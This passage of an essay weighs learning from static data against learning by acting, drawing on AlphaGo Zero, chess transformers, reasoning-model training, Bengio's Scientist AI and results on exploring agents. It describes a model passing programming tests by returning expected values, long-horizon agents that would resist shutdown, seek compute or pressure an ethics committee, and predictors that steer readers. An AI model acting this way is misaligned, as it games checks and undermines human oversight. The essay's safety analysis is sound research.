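The 99.9% estimate also measures what developers spent, and the last 0.1% could still add a lot. One commenter accepted that prediction gives a system mostly intelligence and little agency, but expected that enough prediction would eventually produce agency, particularly if the training text recorded the actions of earlier versions of the model. To find out how much each kind of training adds, researchers need a subject that a system can learn both ways.

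### Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. Its network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. These numbers guide a search of 1,600 simulations before each move, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices and the game's winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

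For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games. They tested both kinds of network on professional games.

| | Learned from human games | Learned from self-play, 3 days | Learned from self-play, 40 days (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

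A predictor that called every game even would have an error of 0.25. The network trained on human games was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught networks were better at predicting who would win. (A sentence in the researchers' manuscript gives the second result the other way round, but the figures in its own table contradict it.)

The human-trained program played better only at the start, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but also drew on human games and hand-designed inputs.

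The better source of data depends on what the system is supposed to know. Human game records are better for predicting what a professional Go player would do, but self-play was much better for finding the best move, and it discovered corner sequences that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about *ladders*, long chases that end in a capture, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, understood them only late in its training.

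By pursuing a goal, AlphaGo Zero produced data that no archive contained. But it acted only inside a computer that had been given the rules, so it could calculate the result of any move. This example supports Gwern's argument about choices internal to the machine. It is much weaker evidence about chemistry, where a program would also have to discover the rules.

Much of the program's strength also came from searching during the game. With search, the larger version was rated 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, a little below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

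### Chess players that only read

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a system can learn chess from game records alone. The researchers trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess. The models received no rewards, no picture of the board and no rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

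A perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players in its data do, so on average it can't do better than the best of them. But developers can set the model to play its most probable move nearly every time. Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move. Forty find it, and the other 60 divide evenly among six mistakes. An imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, while a model that picks the most common move plays it every time.

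With this change, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where a weak player's blunder would probably have decided the game.

Averaging fails when people make the same mistake, so if all 60 players had fallen into one trap, the model would fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain depends on varied players in the data, and their model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players. A system that reads scientific papers could likewise average out the errors of individual laboratories, but not an error that the whole field shares.

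In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave their networks better training data. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, rate every legal move in each position. The 15.3 billion ratings would have taken one machine about 24 years to produce. Their largest network learned to predict the ratings and then played whichever move it rated highest, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess.

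They also ran a tournament among computer players. It included AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the same tradition.

| Player | Searches while playing? | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's ratings | No | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, move network only | No | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, position-rating network only | No | 1992 |
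| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 |
| Leela, move network only | No | 2292 |
| Leela, position-rating network only | No | 2418 |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish, with the time limit used for the ratings | Yes | 2711 |

The network that never chose a move during training played better than AlphaZero's networks did without search, and about as well as Leela's move network. These comparisons are rough, since AlphaZero's network has about a tenth as many parameters and the programs trained differently. But they show that a passive learner can become very strong, at least when its data also covers bad moves. The passive Atari networks failed largely because their data lacked that coverage, whereas the chess data included Stockfish's ratings of even obviously bad moves.

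But the ratings came from a system that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Stockfish's evaluation of positions came partly from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The network learned from the results of all this and was still about 400 points weaker than its teacher.

Leela's networks learn from games in which the program searches, but some can now play without search. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of them plays at grandmaster level by choosing each move in a single pass through the network. In both cases, training depended on search, but the trained network didn't search when it played. However, Stockfish could rate a move in a twentieth of a second, and the equivalent in science may be an experiment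 that takes a year.

### What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Barak's estimate described models from 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1 began a line of *reasoning models*, which go through a long stage of reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

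In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that, after this stage, a model that had previously only learned to predict text scored more than 70% on problems from a difficult American school competition, up from about 16%. DeepSeek later said the reinforcement learning behind its R1 model cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for the final training run of the underlying model. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The figure of 99.9% is therefore out of date, although all these systems still begin by learning to predict text.

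Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already had. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

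Training can make a model more reliable but less varied. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

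A second result from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded one model, Qwen2.5-Math, for giving wrong answers, and its score on a standard test still rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. The rewards can't have taught it mathematics, so they must have brought out habits it already had. The effect mostly disappeared with other families of models.

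On the other side, Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models did better. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

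I think part of this dispute is about words.

A language model gives some small probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts even the original model would eventually write any proof. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would write the whole proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 98%, it succeeds about once in three. Training that only "draws out" existing ability can therefore decide whether a long argument ever gets written. This would matter most for the long proofs of 2026, although outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to them, because the companies disclose little about how they train their models.

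Pursuing a reward can also teach a system the wrong thing. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing code that just returned the expected values. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a sign that effective AIs become more driven. It is also an example of a system getting better at its goal without understanding the problem better.

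Learning from static data has also become harder to distinguish from learning by acting. Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), said much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next one. Developers can cut the dead ends out of a successful attempt and train the new model to predict what remains. The new model learns passively from a record, as Barak describes, but the record comes from a system that was trying to solve problems, as Gwern would expect. AlphaGo Zero's training has the same form, since its network learns only to predict the results of searches and games.

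### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI systems will come to learn mainly by acting. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI has used up most of the high-quality human data and that imitation can't carry a system far beyond the people it imitates. They want agents that learn from a long stream of their own actions and the results. The rewards, they say, should come from measured consequences, such as a person's resting heart rate for a health assistant, rather than a human judge's opinion of whether an action looks sensible.

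The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience," by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a language model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They argue that a system has to test its ideas against the world to get past the assumptions of its time.

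AlphaProof is good evidence that acting helps a system learn mathematics, where feedback is quick and easy to get. A health assistant would have to wait for its results and separate the effect of its advice from everything else in the person's life. The historical example is weaker than it seems, because existing records sometimes already support the next theory, as records of Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. Where the records fall short, somebody has to run an experiment, but Silver and Sutton give no separate reason why the system that learns from the result must be the one to run it.

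### Must an agent understand its world?

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. Their proof shows how to extract that model just by observing which goals the agent pursues.

Suppose a lever opens a door some fraction of the time, and we want to know what fraction the agent expects. We tell it to pull the lever 100 times and offer it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. The agent has to choose one before it starts. When *k* is 20 it picks "more than", and when *k* is 95 it picks "at most". If it switches at about 70, we can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time. The estimate is more precise for longer sequences of pulls, and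 less precise the more often the agent chooses badly.

The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states, fixed rules and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent pursues goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

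The theorem shows that every sufficiently general agent has a world model, but it leaves open whether other things have one too, so it doesn't support claim (d). A simulation of the lever also contains the figure of 70%, and it has no goals. The proof works the same way whether the agent learned its model by pulling the lever itself or from a record of somebody else's pulls.

The agent needs a model because its goals are varied. A system trained for a single task can often rely on rules of thumb, whether the task is to win one game or to predict one kind of data, as with the network that learned orbits without learning gravity. An oracle that had to answer questions about every possible sequence of pulls could not rely on rules of thumb either, and would need to know the same 70% even though it would never pull the lever.

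## Could an oracle choose experiments without becoming an agent?

An oracle can learn how often the lever works from a record of somebody pulling it. If there is no record, somebody must choose and run a new experiment. On step three of the ladder, the system chooses the experiment and people carry it out. The most developed plan for such a system is *Scientist AI*, the AI without goals that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Later that year Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*.

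### How Scientist AI would pick an experiment

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions using these weights. A neural network approximates the average, because there are far too many theories to list. The system has to give weight to several theories, because if it were certain of one, it would assign no value to further tests, like the biologist who was certain of the eighth gene.

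In the survey of exercise and sleep, three models fitted the answers equally well: exercise improves sleep (A), good sleep leads people to exercise (B), and neither affects the other (C). If the inference machine gives each a weight of one third, it can calculate the expected information gain of the next study.

- Another survey yields 0 bits, because all three models predict the same answers.
- A large trial that makes people exercise yields about 0.92 bits, because it separates A from the other two.
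- A large trial of a perfect sleeping pill also yields about 0.92 bits, because it separates B from the other two.

If the exercise trial finds no effect, B and C remain, and the sleep trial would then yield one more bit.

Most sciences have too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues want to train a network to propose them. In each training round, the system takes a candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to the weights, and generates a result from that theory's predictions. It then compares the result's probability under that theory with its average probability under all the theories. For one participant in the exercise trial, a round might draw model A and a good night's sleep. Model A gives that result a probability of 0.9 and the average is 0.63, so the round scores log₂(0.9/0.63), or about half a bit. The average score over many rounds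 is the expected information gain.

One network learns to estimate this figure for any experiment, and another learns to propose higher-scoring experiments more often. The training does not involve a laboratory. People then carry out the proposed experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

Bengio's later statements put less weight on experiments. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared the system to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data and doesn't plan experiments, though he added that people could later use it to plan them. He also said that the system should get no feedback during training from its own effects on the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal requirement called *consequence invariance*. Developers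 may not reward or prefer a version of the predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. New observations may enter only as extra data for a later training run.

This requirement is awkward for science, because each round of results would have to wait for the next training run. People could instead include the new results in the question, since the predictor answers questions of the form "how probable is y, given x?". But the 2025 plan describes turning Scientist AI into an agent with a very similar loop, in which each query contains the system's earlier answers and the observations that followed. A quick series of experiments therefore comes close to the arrangement Bengio wants to avoid, and the main difference is whether people make real decisions between queries.

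### Is ranking experiments a goal?

An oracle can rank experiments by information gain without wanting any of them to be run. The ranking resembles the preference between outcomes that makes a system goal-directed, but each experiment's gain follows from the theories and the weights assigned to them.

One commenter on the forum summary by Bengio and colleagues thinks this distinction is too sharp, because a system trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs as moves. For example, the network that learned to predict Stockfish's ratings played at grandmaster level when its top-rated move was always the one played. Similarly, a robot that always runs the top experiment on an oracle's list forms an agent together with the oracle.

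A reply to this comment argues that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the more of the world lies between the system and the result. By these three measures, training a ranker on made-up results carries little risk, while training it on whether its past proposals led to discoveries would carry much more, even if it produced the same kind of list.

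The number of steps the system plans ahead also matters. Suppose a laboratory can do one thing a month for three months. A routine test yields half a bit of information. Building a better microscope yields none, but every test after that yields two bits.

- A system that looks one month ahead scores the routine test at 0.5 and the microscope at 0. It makes the same choice every month and collects 1.5 bits.
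- A system that looks three months ahead starts with the microscope and collects 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

Persuading the ethics committee to drop its rules on consent could, like the microscope, raise each later test to two bits. The one-month system would then score this plan at zero and never suggest it, but the three-month system would put it first, because the calculation is the same as for the microscope. Getting more computing power or preventing a shutdown would also score zero over one month but highly over a longer period.

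A short horizon is therefore a real protection, but it also rules out building the microscope. People can make up for this by deciding for themselves to build instruments, or by asking for the best sequence from a list of steps they are willing to take. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest excluding from the question any plan that tampers with the source of the information, though this works only for the kinds of tampering that somebody thought to exclude.

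A network that invents experiments is riskier than one that scores a given list, because it learns to find whatever gets a high score. That can include experiments that score well only because the estimate is wrong. In his 2025 talk, Bengio also wanted to rule out training in which the system anticipates the effects of its own outputs and learns to benefit from them. It isn't clear that the experiment generator meets this condition, because it learns from the predicted results of running the experiments it proposes. LawZero describes a neutral estimator that checks the generator, which would catch some bad proposals but not those that exploit the estimator's own errors.

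A predictor might also develop goals that nobody gave it. Bengio thinks this is very unlikely, and explains why with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of playing a winning game. Deceiving people into a disaster would likewise take many wrong answers that all fit together. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues expressed this as a bound:

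chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If R were one in a trillion and C a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. These figures are only illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small but have not measured them. Go programs find winning games easily once training rewards winning, so the argument depends on never rewarding the predictor for steering events. It would not hold if a developer trained the predictor on the success of its experiments.

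### An agent whose goal is information

In 2013, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described a *knowledge-seeking agent* that starts with every computable theory of its environment, as Solomonoff's reasoner does, and chooses the actions it expects to yield the most information over its lifetime. Orseau had earlier designed a version that sought surprising observations instead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts this earlier agent, which could watch static on a television for ever because every frame is unpredictable. The later agent would stop watching, because the frames do not help it choose between theories.

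*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that knowledge-seeking agents learn their environment more effectively because they focus on exploring. The later version of the agent also learns to predict the results of actions it did not take.

If this agent had a lifetime of one step, it would choose the same experiment as the one-month system, but it would also run the experiment. With a long lifetime, it would target the microscope or the ethics committee, depending on which it expected to yield more information. It would value an experiment on a person the same as one on a stone if it learned equally much from both. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would learn nothing afterwards. A long horizon and the power to act would be enough to produce this behavior without any ill will.

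### Why thorough explorers come to grief

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about exploration. It considers an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This is a modest standard, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

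They also assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost the maximum reward for ever. Then, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose any recurring opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning that it can no longer destroy itself. Incapacitation would deprive an advanced agent in the real world of much of its ability, since almost any useful power can also do harm. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

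The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button nine times without benefit. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with an environment that gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth press. An agent that stops at nine is not optimal in that environment, so it has to press a tenth time, and then an eleventh. The same holds for any plan that a program could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If some plan has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further attempts.

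One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know. Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem of irreversible experiments by assuming that an agent can always return to where it was before.

Agents with a less demanding standard can avoid this. An agent that maximises the reward it expects, given its beliefs, may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step, after which it gives 1, or else it never gives anything. The agent should try the second action early on. But if that action gives nothing at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that it never will, and it expects to lose more reward by trying again than it would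 gain. The agent then stops trying, although it might be wrong.

The theorem does not cover a learner whose experiments other people can veto, because that learner no longer tries everything. It is guaranteed neither to become optimal nor to be destroyed. But if it never stops proposing new things, the risk still accumulates, only more slowly. Suppose people catch 99% of the dangerous attempts, which cuts the risk per attempt from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. The chance of surviving 5,000 attempts rises to 95%, but after 500,000 attempts it is again below 1%. Better vetoes allow more experiments before an accident, but the risk can stay low only if the learner eventually stops trying new things or the worst outcome of its experiments is tolerable.

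Cohen and colleagues think vetoes are the best solution if a human mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, because vetoes interfere so little with the learner. But they doubt that mentors always can. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is too complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when a machine proposes it.

They therefore designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to the mentor. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. In a small simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it learns about new actions only when the mentor tries them, so the mentor's imagination limits what it can discover.

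### Can people judge the experiments?

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would propose experiments for people to approve, an approach that Cohen and colleagues doubt. To help the approvers, a second copy of the system would estimate the probability that an experiment will do harm and block it if that probability exceeds a set limit. The approvers could also ask for the reasons behind any step of a proposal.

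This helps when at least one of the system's theories predicts the danger. But the most informative experiments are those whose results the theories disagree about, and the theories may also disagree about safety. Suppose 19 equally weighted theories imply that a new compound is harmless and a twentieth implies that it explodes. The estimated risk is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the test that would show whether it explodes. People could instead test a speck of the compound behind a blast shield.

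If none of the theories predicts the explosion, the guardrail will not block the test. The explanation given to the approvers comes from the same theories, so it will contain no warning either. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough to recognise the relevant hazards. Still, a chemist who is worried for reasons the system lacks can refuse the test, whereas an agent with the same theories would make the same mistake and nobody would have a chance to stop it.

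### Predictions that change what they predict

A system with hidden goals could use its answers to steer the people who read them. The 2025 plan guards against this by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it unread. Critics object that such predictions will be wrong about the real world, where people read them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* describes the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself as one of the plan's philosophically difficult claims.

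Suppose 1,000 people will be admitted to hospital with flu if nobody reads the oracle's forecast, and publishing a forecast leads enough people to get vaccinated to prevent 0.4 admissions for every admission forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 1,000, only 600 people are admitted. If it publishes a forecast of 714, about 714 people are admitted, because 1,000 − 0.4 × 714 ≈ 714.

The objection matters little for most laboratory experiments, because a molecule reacts the same way whatever anyone predicted. It matters more for trials on people, who may feel better because they expect to.

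The 2026 paper instead has the predictor treat the release of an answer as an intervention and work out what would follow from each possible answer. Separate code then picks an answer that remains true after its release, which is 714 in the flu example. Sometimes several answers would remain true. If a bank will collapse when the oracle predicts collapse and survive when it predicts survival, either prediction would be accurate, and choosing one means choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues want this choice to follow explicit rules in code that people can inspect. Choosing experiments can pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The exercise and sleep trials, for example, tie at 0.92 bits, so something has to break the tie.

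### How much slower would it be?

A system that waits for people to approve its experiments will fall behind one that acts on its own, but how far depends on how long the experiments take. A one-day wait for approval adds about 1% to a three-month trial, but it makes each round of a ten-minute robotic test 145 times as long.

Approving tests in batches saves some of the time. The chemist looking for the concentration at which her protein clumps needed ten approvals for ten tests, each chosen after the last. She could instead run nine evenly spaced tests at once, which narrows the range to a tenth, and then do the same twice more within the narrowed range. This gives about the same precision with 27 tests but only three approvals.

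People can also approve a range of experiments in advance and let machines work within it, as on step four of the ladder. A system called The AI Scientist goes further and takes research from the first idea to the finished paper by itself. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a 2025 machine-learning conference, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). Its experiments are computer programs, so they need no chemicals or patients, but software can also do damage. According to The Times of Israel, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

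The table compares four arrangements for a search that needs ten one-hour tests in sequence, where each human decision takes a day.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | Who runs it | What is lost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle as adviser | People, and the oracle scores their ideas | People | People | Ten days, plus the time people need to think of each test |
| Scientist AI | The oracle | People, for each test or batch | People | Ten days, or about three with batches |
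| Closed loop | The system, within a range people have set | People, once | Robots | One day |
| Autonomous agent | The agent | Nobody outside the agent | The agent | Nothing |

The closed loop loses little time, but people who approve a range also approve every sequence of steps within it, including sequences they would never have thought of. Dangers in those sequences are the ones mentors are most likely to miss.

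LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its current research is moving towards agentic extensions. When the wider system needs to search or use tools, it explains, separate code that people can audit will do so, with a guardrail to withhold risky answers. The safety argument covers only the predictor, so an agent built around it, such as a Scientist AI connected to a robotic laboratory, would need a new argument.

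Bengio argues that faster rivals should slow down as well. In November 2026 he called on companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. If rivals carry on, waiting for approval will be the greatest disadvantage in fields with quick experiments, such as software and automated chemistry, and will hardly matter where a trial takes years.
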